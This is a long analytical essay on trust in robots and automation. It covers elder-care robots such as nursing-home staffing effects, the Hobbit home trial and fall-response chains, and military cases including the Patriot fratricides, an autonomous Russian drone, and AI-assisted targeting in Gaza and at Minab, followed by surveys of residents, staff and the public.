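*Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) used a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes to study the effect of robots on staffing. That year, 26% of the homes had at least one robot, up from 17.6% a year earlier. Monitoring robots, which alert staff when someone has left their bed or fallen, were the most common type and were in 14.9% of homes. Robots that help staff lift people were in 7.7%, robots that help residents move, bathe or use the toilet in 5.3%, and communication robots in 2.8%.

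A nursing home may buy robots because it can't find staff, so simply comparing homes with and without robots would be misleading. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in robot subsidies between Japan's prefectures. Some prefectures planned to subsidise more than one robot per nursing home and others none, but the two groups had similar labour markets. If homes in the prefectures with larger subsidies had more robots and also more staff, and nothing else relevant set those prefectures apart, the robots probably explain the extra staff.

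By this method, getting a robot led to 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and 26% more staff overall. Managers were also less likely to say that keeping staff was a problem. The simple comparison showed a difference of only 3% to 8%, which Eggleston and colleagues suggest was too low because homes with hiring problems were the ones buying robots. That is plausible, but 26% is a surprisingly large effect for machines that were usually subsidized by at most 100,000 yen (about US$1,000) each. Other local policies that coincided with the subsidies could have inflated the estimate, although the researchers adjusted for several, including subsidies for recruiting workers.

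These results count against the Sparrows' prediction that care providers would use robots to employ fewer people, but less strongly than they seem to. All the growth was among staff on flexible contracts, who often work part-time. The number of care workers on such contracts roughly doubled, from an average of about 12 per home. The survey did not record hours, so a home that replaced three full-time carers with six part-time ones would appear to have gained staff. Its residents might get no more care than before, and more of it might come from people they do not know.

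Stanford University, where two of the researchers work, announced the study under the headline *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*. The claim about quality goes beyond the study's main estimates, which concern staffing, retention and revenue. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, a separate study by three of the same economists, provides better evidence on quality. Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston surveyed homes in 2020 and 2022 and found that those that adopted robots used restraints less and had fewer pressure sores. Carers also shifted their effort towards tasks that need a human touch, the opposite of what Wright saw.

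The type of robot may explain the disagreement. In Lee and colleagues' surveys, the link with staffing was strongest for monitoring robots, which can save carers some walking, whereas Hug, Paro and Pepper all needed someone to bring them out and put them away. The disagreement may also arise because managers and care workers see different things. In Eggleston and colleagues' 2020 survey of more than 700 managers, 87.6% agreed that non-wearable lifting robots reduce physical strain. Wright's care workers might have agreed with that too and still not used Hug.

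### Three weeks with Hobbit

A European research project built Hobbit, a wheeled robot with one arm and a touch screen, to help old people stay in their own homes for longer. It could pick things up from the floor, give reminders, play music and patrol the home to check that its user was all right. Eighteen people who lived alone in Austria, Greece and Sweden each had one for three weeks and used it however they liked. Unlike care homes, their homes had no staff to free the robot when it got stuck.

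*User Experience Results of Setting Free a Service Robot for Older Adults* (Vincze, Bajones and colleagues, 2017) reports how a robot performed over a total of 372 days. Users most appreciated its ability to pick up objects, but this worked without difficulty only 18% of the time. Navigation was much better, with a service rate of over 98%. The robot was mainly meant to make people feel safer, but users' scores on a questionnaire about falling did not improve. Their emotional attachment to the robot weakened over their three weeks with it, mainly because of the technical problems.

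Researchers also visited the seven Swedish users, all women aged 76 to 90. *Implications of Doing Research on Socially Assistive Robots in Real Homes* (Frennert, Eftring and Östlund, 2017) describes a retired engineer of 78 who put her glasses case on the floor and pointed at it. After about 45 seconds the robot announced it had detected the case. It drove closer, turned its head and said it could not detect an object. She moved the case to where the robot seemed to be looking and waited another minute. Then she sent the robot back to its dock and picked up the case with a gripper she already owned.

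Other failures were more disturbing. If someone moved a chair, or a corridor was narrow, the robot could lose track of where it was and run into furniture and walls. A member of the project team then had to fix the problem. The women also could not turn the robot off, because its cameras and arm would then need recalibrating, which only the team could do.

Most of the women complained that the patrols and reminders worked only once in a while. The researchers found the reason in the robot's logs. When the women wanted the robot to charge, they often pressed a button marked "rest", not knowing that it suspended the robot's safety patrols. The designers had meant the button for when a user went out or went to bed, so that the robot would not raise a false alarm. The researchers would have concluded that the robot was faulty if they had only interviewed the women, and might have concluded that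 the women didn't want the patrols if they had only read the logs.

The robot lost much of its appeal within three weeks. The women went back to their own televisions and computers, and used the robot more when visitors came. They all thought it would suit someone older and frailer than themselves. So a user who praises a robot in an interview may not mean that she would rely on it herself. Frennert and colleagues recommend that long-term studies last at least two months, so that the novelty wears off. They also recommend correcting faults during the study, since people who meet the same fault every day will keep reporting it or give up on the robot.

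### From wariness to habit

Managers who introduce robots often describe a quick change from suspicion to affection. In The Straits Times' *Robots to mingle with seniors at care centres in Singapore* (2026), Andy Seet, the chief operating officer of the care provider PCF Sparkle Care, says that old people were wary at first in an informal trial of two small robots, Lovot and Kebbi, but that after a week some who never spoke had begun to talk or sing to them. This is the impression of a company that had bought the robots, and novelty could still explain a change seen after a week. In February 2026 the company and the Singapore University of Social Sciences began a formal study with about 70 older people at four centres. They planned to run it for about six months, which is long enough to see whether such changes last.

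People can also abandon a robot quickly, as happened at a care centre in Beijing. The centre opened in March 2026, and The Straits Times' *‘You don’t feel so alone’*, an article supplied by the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, calls it a successful trial. Local officials say the centre has deployed 43 robots and withdrawn about 10 for changes after comments from users. The operator says its massage robots are fully booked every day, though the price looks heavily subsidised. She also says a life-size humanoid modelled on the poet Su Dongpo, which cost over 600,000 yuan, was removed after a few days because almost nobody used it. It could recite verse, but old people tried it once and found it met no real need.

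Withdrawing nearly a quarter of the robots isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a centre that removes unsuitable machines is safer than one that keeps them for show. But the officials' figure doesn't separate robots that were unpopular from those that broke down or hurt somebody, which a family choosing a centre would want to know.

Other figures from China come from companies. In the Global Times, another state newspaper, the manufacturer UBTECH claims that its software for companion robots recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. If the company measured the accuracy on healthy young faces, the result would mean little for a resident whose face is half paralysed by a stroke.

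People who keep a device for months develop rules about when to trust it. In *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used wristbands or other health monitors for at least four months. Like robot users, they have to judge a machine whose workings they cannot see.

At first, people judged the devices by price and brand. One participant chose a device that cost over 300 yuan instead of one that cost over 70, although the displays looked similar, because they thought something so cheap couldn't be accurate. Once people were using the devices, they were impressed by activity on the screen. One user suspected that a device showing only a heart rate was displaying a made-up number, and preferred one with curves and graphs, despite admitting that they didn't understand them. Repeated disconnections or a tight strap also made people doubt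 the readings.

Later, the wearers checked the readings against how they felt. One person believed a report of bad sleep only on days when they felt tired. Another trusted the device during a run but not while sitting down. These rules are sensible, and people who follow them are not trusting blindly, but they can check only what they can feel. High blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, so a wearer who felt fine would believe a monitor that missed it and might doubt one that gave a correct warning.

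Meng and colleagues call this mismatch between what users can see and what they would need to know an "observability gap". Their participants had come to rely on the devices for some purposes and not others without knowing how the devices fail. The researchers relied on what participants remembered and did not test the devices. Something similar may have happened in Singapore, where an 80-year-old woman with dementia told reporters that with Lovot she needn't worry about anyone repeating what she said. Lovot can't speak, so it can't repeat her words. But the Singapore study collects data through cameras built into the robots, which she could not have learned from Lovot's behavior.

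People cannot tell from their own bodies whether a fall detector is working. On most days nobody falls and the detector stays silent, as it would if it were broken. After a year without alarms, a resident may feel that the detector is reliable, although there may have been no falls for it to detect.

### A suspected fall at night

Suppose an 82-year-old woman lives alone with a robot that works like Hobbit. At two in the morning she slips on her way to the bathroom and can't get up.

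The robot has to detect a fall before it can respond to one. Hobbit patrolled every three hours, so a person who fell at a random time between patrols would wait an hour and a half on average. At night she might wait until morning, because users were supposed to press "rest" at bedtime, which turned off the patrols. She could still call for help by voice or with a call button, but only if she was conscious and near enough. In a survey that the Hobbit team carried out before building the robot, about 62% of respondents wanted it to be active at night. Even a robot on patrol might not reach her, because Hobbit was 56 centimetres wide and some doorways measured only 60.

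A pendant or a fixed sensor in the bathroom could detect this sooner. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, favour combining robots with such sensors. But she may have left the pendant by the bed, and Vincze and colleagues found that people do not welcome sensors all over their homes.

If the robot finds a woman missing from her bed, it asks whether she is there. If she doesn't answer, she may be unconscious, but she may also have gone to stay with her sister or taken out her hearing aid. A reply can also be misleading, because she may say she is fine after hitting her head, or the robot may mishear her. The robot can ask again more loudly, but it cannot examine her.

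The robot should hand over to a person at this point. A reasonable rule would be to call for help if it gets no clear answer within a minute or two, or if it detects someone on the floor, whatever she says. She may have good reasons to refuse an ambulance, but she can explain them to her daughter. The robot should not decide on its own that all is well, because missing a fall is much worse than making an unnecessary call.

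Hobbit's next step was to phone relatives or neighbours from a list. At two in the morning they are asleep, perhaps with their phones on silent. If there are three people on the list and each has a 60% chance of waking up and answering, nobody answers about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064). This assumes that their chances of answering are independent, but in August they may all be on holiday. An answering machine can also pick up, and the robot may count that as a successful call. It should keep calling until a person confirms that they have taken over, for example by pressing a key, and the last number it tries should be an alarm service that has staff at night.

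The call may also fail because the internet connection is down. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that a robot keep its local functions running in that case and show clearly which services are unavailable. But a woman lying on the bathroom floor cannot see a message on a screen in the hall. It would be safer for the alarm service to check the connection regularly and phone someone when the robot goes offline.

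Suppose her daughter answers. She lives forty minutes away and asks to see the room, but the robot blurs its pictures to protect her mother's privacy. Blurring is a good default, and the two could agree in advance that an emergency overrides it. The neighbour lives closer but has no key. Each of these failures would leave the woman on the floor even though the robot had detected her fall.

The later steps are easier in a care home because staff are in the building at night, they make rounds, and the home has set out whom to call next. The alert goes to a nurse who can be at the bedside in two minutes. But she may be lifting another resident, or a colleague may have muted the alarm after repeated false ones. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that staff may disable a system that adds to their mental load, however good it is technically. The alert therefore has to pass to a second person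 if the nurse does not confirm it in time.

A family can test part of how a home robot responds to a fall. If a relative lies down on the bathroom floor during the day, the family will learn whether the robot finds her and phones for help, but not who would answer the call at night.

### Counting falls and faults

When a robot misses a fall, the fall doesn't appear in its log, so someone else has to notice and record it. Care homes have procedures and audits that help with this, but Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues point out that record-keeping in private homes varies widely. The only witness may be the person who fell, who may not remember how long they lay there. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues propose judging these systems by false alarms per day and time to recover from a fault, as well as by accuracy. Hobbit would have done badly on recovery time, because a robot that got lost stayed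 lost until a team member relocated it.

Even where homes do count falls, the totals can be hard to interpret. In a research brief for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Lee and colleagues report that homes with more mobility robots, which help residents with daily physical activities, also had more falls. They suggest that problems can arise when vulnerable people use new technology to move around more. A resident who starts walking to the dining room has more chances to fall than one who stays in her chair, but she may still be better off. The falls would be worrying if the robots were tipping people over. Or the homes may have bought these robots because their residents were already unsteady.

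To separate these explanations, a home would need to record, for each fall, whether the resident was using the robot, what the robot was doing, who found her, how long she had been on the floor and how badly she was hurt. It would also need to record how much residents walked, so that it could calculate falls per hour of walking.

The record also needs to include the user's account. If one of the Swedish women had fallen after pressing "rest", the log would have correctly shown that she had switched off the patrols herself. An investigator who relied only on the log would have blamed her and left the button unchanged.

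## Military robots in use, their accidents and soldiers' attachment to them

When a military machine kills the wrong people, the army that used it usually holds an inquiry. Investigators can use recordings, wreckage and witnesses, while a family trying to find out why their mother lay on the bathroom floor all night may have only a log and her hazy memory. One of the best-studied cases involves Patriot, an American air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and fires missiles to shoot them down. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, two of its eleven launches hit allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

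Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) describes how the US Army came to rely on the automatic mode. Hawley, a psychologist, worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years and led the Army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant after the accidents.

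### Two allied aircraft

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado fighter-bomber as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew believed they were under attack. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to a British inquiry quoted in *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did, killing both men in the Tornado.

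Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the Patriot battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Ding writes that pilots already feared flying near Patriots because the radars so often locked on to their planes.

After the Tornado's destruction, commanders wanted another check before anything fired. They had crews put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. About a week later, radar interference caused Patriot to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare to fire, but he either did not know or forgot in the rush that a ready launcher would fire by itself in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. When the Patriot missile switched on its own seeker, it found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US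 Navy F/A-18C, killing the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

The commanders had added a human decision to an automatic system, but the person making the decision did not understand what it would do.

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot units in the field, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected friendly pilots, but Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to get permission. In effect, the Air Force had gone from relying on Patriot too much to hardly relying on it at all, though luckily there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at.

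### Why the crews fired

Hawley mainly blames the Army for leaving undertrained crews to supervise a nearly automatic system. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where objects are much easier to confuse. The Army originally told crews not to use the automatic mode, but it became complacent after Patriot seemed to do well in that mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. It cut training, used less experienced crews and taught them to trust the system without question. Their exercises were largely rote drills.

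The difference between Safeguard and Patriot matters because how far a label can be trusted depends on what else is in the sky. Suppose software recognises every real missile but mistakes one friendly aircraft in 200 for a missile. The table shows how often its "missile" label would be right.

| Real missiles among approaching objects | Chance that the label is right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 96% |
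| 1 in 100 | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% |

These figures are hypothetical, but Iraq's air force stayed on the ground in 2003, so nearly every aircraft Patriot detected was friendly. A crew that knew only that the system was very accurate could not have worked out how little to trust the label it gave the Tornado.

Hawley's explanation fits both the crew's acceptance of the label in the Tornado case and the officer's mistaken order before the F/A-18 was hit. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic operation in a 1992 paper, and one of the lead technical specialists on the Army's inquiry later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

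Ding looks for earlier causes in how the Army bought the software. The manufacturer, Raytheon, followed a "waterfall" process, in which engineers fix the requirements first and soldiers try the system only near the end, when changing the basic design is too expensive. Patriot's technology for telling friend from foe had already performed poorly in training exercises. Tests had also shown that the system might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody fixed this or taught crews about it. This history explains the Tornado shootdown well but the F/A-18 shootdown less well, because the false track in the second case came from several Patriot radars operating close together, an interaction that would have been hard to foresee.

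The procurement account also covers a 1991 failure in which Patriot did not fire and a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. A timing error, which even more alert operators could hardly have noticed, made Patriot's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

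Ding thinks that even experienced crews could have done little in 2003, because they had so little time and information for overruling the system. Hawley's view is closer to Ding's than it first appears, since he too criticises how the Army buys systems, and he thinks people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. A general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

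The Army has since taught crews to question the system's labels, but it has not made training much longer. Hawley reports that crews still make similar mistakes in tests when events depart from the script. This suggests that a few extra lessons are not enough, though thorough training might still work.

Another explanation comes from comparing the Army's Patriot units with US Navy ships that use Aegis, a highly automated system for tracking and shooting at aircraft and missiles. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes Aegis crews who practise constantly and captains who decide in advance what the ship may fire at automatically, so the automation carries out decisions that somebody on board has thought about. According to Hawley, Patriot crews often move to other jobs before they become proficient. The comparison does more to explain why the Army ignored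 warnings for years than why the software mistook a particular plane for a missile.

But the Navy learned some of its caution from a disaster of its own. On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Unlike Patriot in 2003, Aegis supplied accurate data, which showed the plane climbing. The crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking plane would. Ding attributes part of this error to the display, which did not show whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height. Operators had to compare readings taken at different times, in combat, with only about four minutes between the plane's appearance on radar and the decision to fire. Years earlier, one of the engineers had argued fiercely for a better display.

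Accidents still happen with Aegis despite good operating habits. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, though both aviators survived. The comparison with Patriot is still useful, but it is based on a few accidents in very different wars.

### The drone over Zaporizhzhia

Patriot crews could have stopped the system. But investigators say the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had no link to an operator when its software chose a target at a petrol station, probably propane tanks.

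Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the same New York Times investigation, give the evidence:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have controlled them.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found small commercial computers of a kind that can run image-recognition software. The manufacturer, Nvidia, identified them from the newspaper's photographs.
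- The data was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials say that they found pictures of the terrain for navigation and code listing the kinds of object that the drone had learned to attack.

The missing antennas and radio silence are weak evidence on their own. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a drone without antennas could simply be following a programmed route. The computer shows that the drone could have recognised objects. The code is the strongest evidence that the drone was meant to choose among them, but only Ukrainian officials and experts have described the code. Reporters saw and photographed the remains of two other drones that had not exploded, but the wreckage of the one that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. That doesn't make its account false, but it is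 a reason to want independent experts to read the code.

Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at an American think tank, told Kramer that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Her statement was conditional, but Tom's Hardware reported it as fact in *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

The drone missed the target its software had chosen. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths therefore resulted from a navigation failure and do not show that the software mistook people for propane tanks. People had already made the most important decision when they sent a bomb to a city petrol station. Propane tanks there stand near civilians, so better recognition would not have made the attack acceptable either.

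The investigation doesn't report how often these drones choose the wrong target. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, says automatic target recognition still makes a significant number of errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). In UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets*, an adviser to Ukraine's president says dozens of drones that can find their own targets now appear near Zaporizhzhia every day. If so, there have been many more attacks than the one investigators examined in detail.

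Ukraine has tested such weapons too. Its former defence minister told the New York Times about trials in Russian-occupied Crimea. Nobody has reported deaths from those trials. Another report claims that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats that claim as unconfirmed.

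### Targets suggested by software in Gaza and Iran

In other recent strikes, people approved each target, and the dispute is about how carefully they checked. In April 2024, +972 Magazine published an article based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, software that the Israeli army used in Gaza. The officers alleged that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. They also said that the army knew the software was wrong in about 10% of cases.

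If these figures are right, one officer could have reviewed all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or five working weeks, and about 3,700 of them would have been marked by mistake. Checking that a target is a man would catch few of these errors.

The army denied this, saying that Lavender was a database for comparing intelligence sources rather than a list of people to attack, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. No inquiry with access to the army's records has published a finding on how long officers spent on each target or how often they rejected one. The six officers make a specific allegation about work they say they did, but their accounts cannot show what happened across the army. The army's statement describes its rules, which officers may not have followed.

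There is more evidence about a strike in Iran, though much of it is second-hand. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. Reported deaths range from more than 150 to at least 168, most of them children. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had stood inside the base's boundary until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026).

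The US military was using the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, to combine intelligence, rank targets and suggest weapons. Military Times reports that Maven used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, to help rank targets and draft legal justifications for strikes. In March, more than 120 members of Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified the target. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American forces in the region, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

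Former officials first blamed people. They told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the base had probably been on a target list that analysts had compiled over decades. Human reviewers would normally recheck such a target in the last day or two before a strike, and could ask for software to compare old and new satellite pictures if they noticed something odd. Nobody has established whether they asked for this at Minab. On this account, more use of AI might have saved the school, since even an internet search would have found it.

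A later Bloomberg account, based on interviews with officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation, blames both people and their reliance on software. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026), an analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, so the school stayed in that database as a military site. The order for an overwhelming assault also left little time to check targets, and the military had cut the staff who work to protect civilians. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, officials said that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

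Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If both the officials and Palantir are right, staff trusted Maven to do a job it was never meant to do, like the family that expects a reminder robot to notice falls. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir has since built tools to flag inconsistencies, which may make that trust more justified.

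Critics often cite the more than 1,000 targets hit in the first 24 hours, but that figure does not show how long anyone checked each one. Fifty reviewers sharing the work equally over those 24 hours could have spent 72 minutes on each target, and five could have spent about seven. Many targets had probably been on file for years anyway. According to the Defense Department's own data, cited by Military Times, Maven identifies objects with roughly 60% accuracy. That figure also has little bearing on Minab, where the building was easy to find but the record of its use was wrong.

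A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not binding and does not establish what Maven contributed. The Pentagon had not published its investigation as of 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Petraeus, a retired general, was giving only his opinion that a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that person may have had only the incorrect record to consult.

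### Robots that carry supplies and the wounded

Most military ground robots in Ukraine carry ammunition, food and water to soldiers at the front and bring the wounded back. They are low vehicles on wheels or tracks, usually steered by an operator over video. Drones make the routes to the front so dangerous that several people can die on a single trip by truck or on foot.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said in April 2026 that ground robots had carried out more than 22,000 missions in three months. The figure comes from a government at war that wants to impress its allies and its enemy. It may also include failed missions, such as when a mine destroys a robot on its way to deliver water.

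Supply robots can earn trust in a way that weapons rarely can. Soldiers waiting for water know within hours whether it has arrived. After a hundred trips along the same track, a unit has a fairly good idea of how many robots get through, and when one fails, the unit usually loses only a machine and some crates. When a program chooses targets, its own side may never learn of a mistake. Even an excellent delivery record would therefore be no evidence that the same robot could safely decide when to fire a gun.

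Evacuation by robot is harder to judge because a person's life is at stake. In November 2025, a Ukrainian medical battalion released footage of what it said was the rescue of a wounded soldier who had been trapped for 33 days. An armoured robot reached him after six failed attempts, and it kept going on a damaged wheel after hitting a mine. But armies publish their successes, so a wounded soldier cannot tell from one video how likely he is to survive the same trip.

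Whether the wounded man should get into the robot depends on the alternative. Suppose the robot has a 70% chance of getting through, four stretcher-bearers have an 85% chance, and a failed trip kills everyone on it. Then an average of 0.3 people die per trip with the robot (0.3 × 1) and 0.75 with the stretcher (0.15 × 5). Here too, someone other than the person at risk decides. A commander who wants to save the most people should send the robot, even though it doubles the wounded man's risk. His comrades might gladly trust the robot with this job while he would rather they came themselves.

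### Soldiers who grow fond of their robots

Soldiers who work with one robot for months can become attached to it. Julie Carpenter, then a researcher at the University of Washington, interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel for a study published in 2013. Their robots approached suspected bombs while the team stayed at a distance. Many called the robots tools, but some also named them, painted the names on them, and felt anger or sadness when an explosion destroyed one. Some held funerals, perhaps partly as a joke. Others saw the robot as an extension of themselves and felt embarrassed when it performed badly.

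Soldiers can be attached to a robot without trusting it. They may be fond of one that breaks down every week, and bomb-disposal teams have plenty of chances to see what their robots can't do. Carpenter was concerned that attachment could make operators hesitate. If an operator is reluctant to send the robot to a bomb, a person may have to go instead, which the robot is meant to prevent. The soldiers told her that their feelings did not affect their decisions. They may be right, but interviews are a poor way to find out, because a soldier who had waited too long might not know it or might not want to say so.

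In the best-known story, told by the defence analyst P. W. Singer in *Wired for War* (2009), a bomb-disposal soldier ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a robot that had been knocked out. The story suggests that attachment can affect decisions, but the soldier may have run for his comrades' sake. A replacement might have taken weeks to arrive, and in the meantime somebody would have had to walk up to the bombs. The story shows that people will take great risks to recover a robot, but without the soldier's own explanation it doesn't show whether attachment is the reason.

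People who hardly know a robot can also grow fond of it. In a 2007 Washington Post article, Joel Garreau described a test of a many-legged robot that cleared mines by stepping on them. It lost a leg with each explosion and crawled on. The robot was working well and as its designer intended, but the colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane.

Care homes use robotic seals largely so that residents will grow fond of them. On the battlefield, soldiers' affection for a robot that carries water does little harm and may even make them look after it better. Affection for a robot that chose targets would be more dangerous, because a crew that regarded it as a comrade might excuse its mistakes, as people do for friends, instead of reporting them. Nobody seems to have studied whether crews would do this.

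### Accidents and the decisions nobody examines

An accident inquiry can establish the order of events, what people saw and which safeguard failed. Without one, few outsiders would know that "ready" meant "fire" in the F/A-18 case. But investigators find causes mostly where they look for them. Ding found that the Navy's 153-page official report on the Vincennes refers to the captain more than 70 times but never mentions the company that developed Aegis. After the F/A-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer who had not stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the board judged him using knowledge he did not have at the time.

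An accident inquiry cannot show how often a system is right, because it starts from a case in which something went wrong. Estimates of how often Patriot went wrong depend on what one counts. Hawley counts two friendly aircraft in eleven launches, or 18%. Ding counts three incidents in twelve engagements, or 25%, by including the F-16, at which Patriot never fired. Both figures are very uncertain because there were so few launches. If each launch had the same independent risk, two hits in eleven would be compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 52%.

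Neither figure counts the aircraft that Patriot did not fire on. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 missions in the 2003 campaign, according to the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon. Patriot therefore shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 missions. This rate is much lower, but it includes many flights that never came near a Patriot and others on which the system may have misidentified the aircraft without firing. Hawley mentions several reported near misses in 1991, but these were anecdotes, and nobody calculated a rate from them.

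An army could check Patriot's labels without waiting for another death, because it knows afterwards where its own aircraft flew. It could compare the flight records with every label Patriot gave those aircraft, whether or not anyone fired. It has no such records for checking software that marks people as militants. If a strike kills a man whom the software marked by mistake, the army may count him as a dead militant and treat the error as evidence that the software works.

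## What older people, carers, soldiers and the public say

Researchers have to ask the people a robot affects whether they would accept it, because logs and inquiries can establish only what the robot did. Most of the people who answer have never used such a robot, so their answers are better evidence of what they want than of how robots behave.

### Residents, relatives and staff

In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) asked people at a nursing home about a planned robot that would find residents, remind them about therapy and walk them there. Five residents, eight carers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders took part. The interviewers asked what mattered at each step, now and with a robot. They then asked participants to pick the three most important values for that step from cards naming 14, such as privacy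 and courtesy. Participants mentioned competence most often, followed by individual treatment, trust and safety.

The groups agreed that the robot must not let anybody fall. They disagreed about how much it should pressure residents and what information it should have about them.

| Situation | Residents | Relatives | Carers and therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A resident refuses therapy | The robot should accept this | It should try to persuade her first; two of the three wanted it to show some polite authority | It should try to persuade her first, and tell staff if she still refuses |
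| Therapy ends | Residents should choose whether to walk back alone | – | One carer would forbid this to residents who cannot judge the danger |
| The robot makes small talk | It may know about their hobbies and old jobs | It should know nothing about the family | Some carers did not want it to discuss family or health in the corridor |
| A resident confides in the robot | One resident expected it to keep the secret | – | Carers agreed, except about her physical or mental condition |

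The disagreement about secrets is probably the most dangerous. A resident who tells the robot that her chest hurts may expect it to keep this private, while the nurse assumes the robot will pass it on. The home could avoid this by telling residents beforehand what the robot will report, though a resident with dementia may forget.

Five residents of one home can't show how common these views are. Staff don't all agree either. Zhong and Schmiedel describe an earlier study of a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. Medical staff worried about the older person's dignity and wanted to stop filming if she asked, while caregivers thought watching her was part of their duty. The designers then wrote software that analyses the movement of her joints instead of storing pictures. This prevents anyone from watching footage of her later, but doesn't settle whether she may refuse the camera.

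The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports two larger surveys from South Korea. In August and September, researchers at Kyung Hee University questioned 104 people aged 65 and over living in the community, and 115 nursing home workers. The older people most wanted robots for safety. 32.7% chose checks while they bathed or used the bathroom, and 30.8% chose help with getting to the bathroom at night. The workers most wanted help with moving people, which they rated as their heaviest burden. Their top choice, at 39.1%, was support for residents while they walk.

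Asked about their worries, 41.3% of the older people thought a robot would be difficult to use, 31.7% disliked the idea of a robot touching them, and 29.8% shared the Sparrows' fear about human contact, worrying that fewer people would come to see them. Staff, however, would most like robots to do work that involves touching residents.

The newspaper does not give the wording of the questions, and the two groups are not quite comparable, because the older people did not live in nursing homes. With 104 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points, and the difference between 32.7% and 30.8% is two people.

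### Polls on weapons that choose targets

Several polls in early 2026 covered AI in war. In January, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries: China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports how appropriate people found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The uses ranged from studying satellite pictures to a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention".

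People in every country liked the automatic system least, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of 4 only in Britain, where it was 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.) The wording may have raised the ratings, because it describes a defensive system and mentions no civilians. A weapon that searched for targets in a town would probably have been rated lower.

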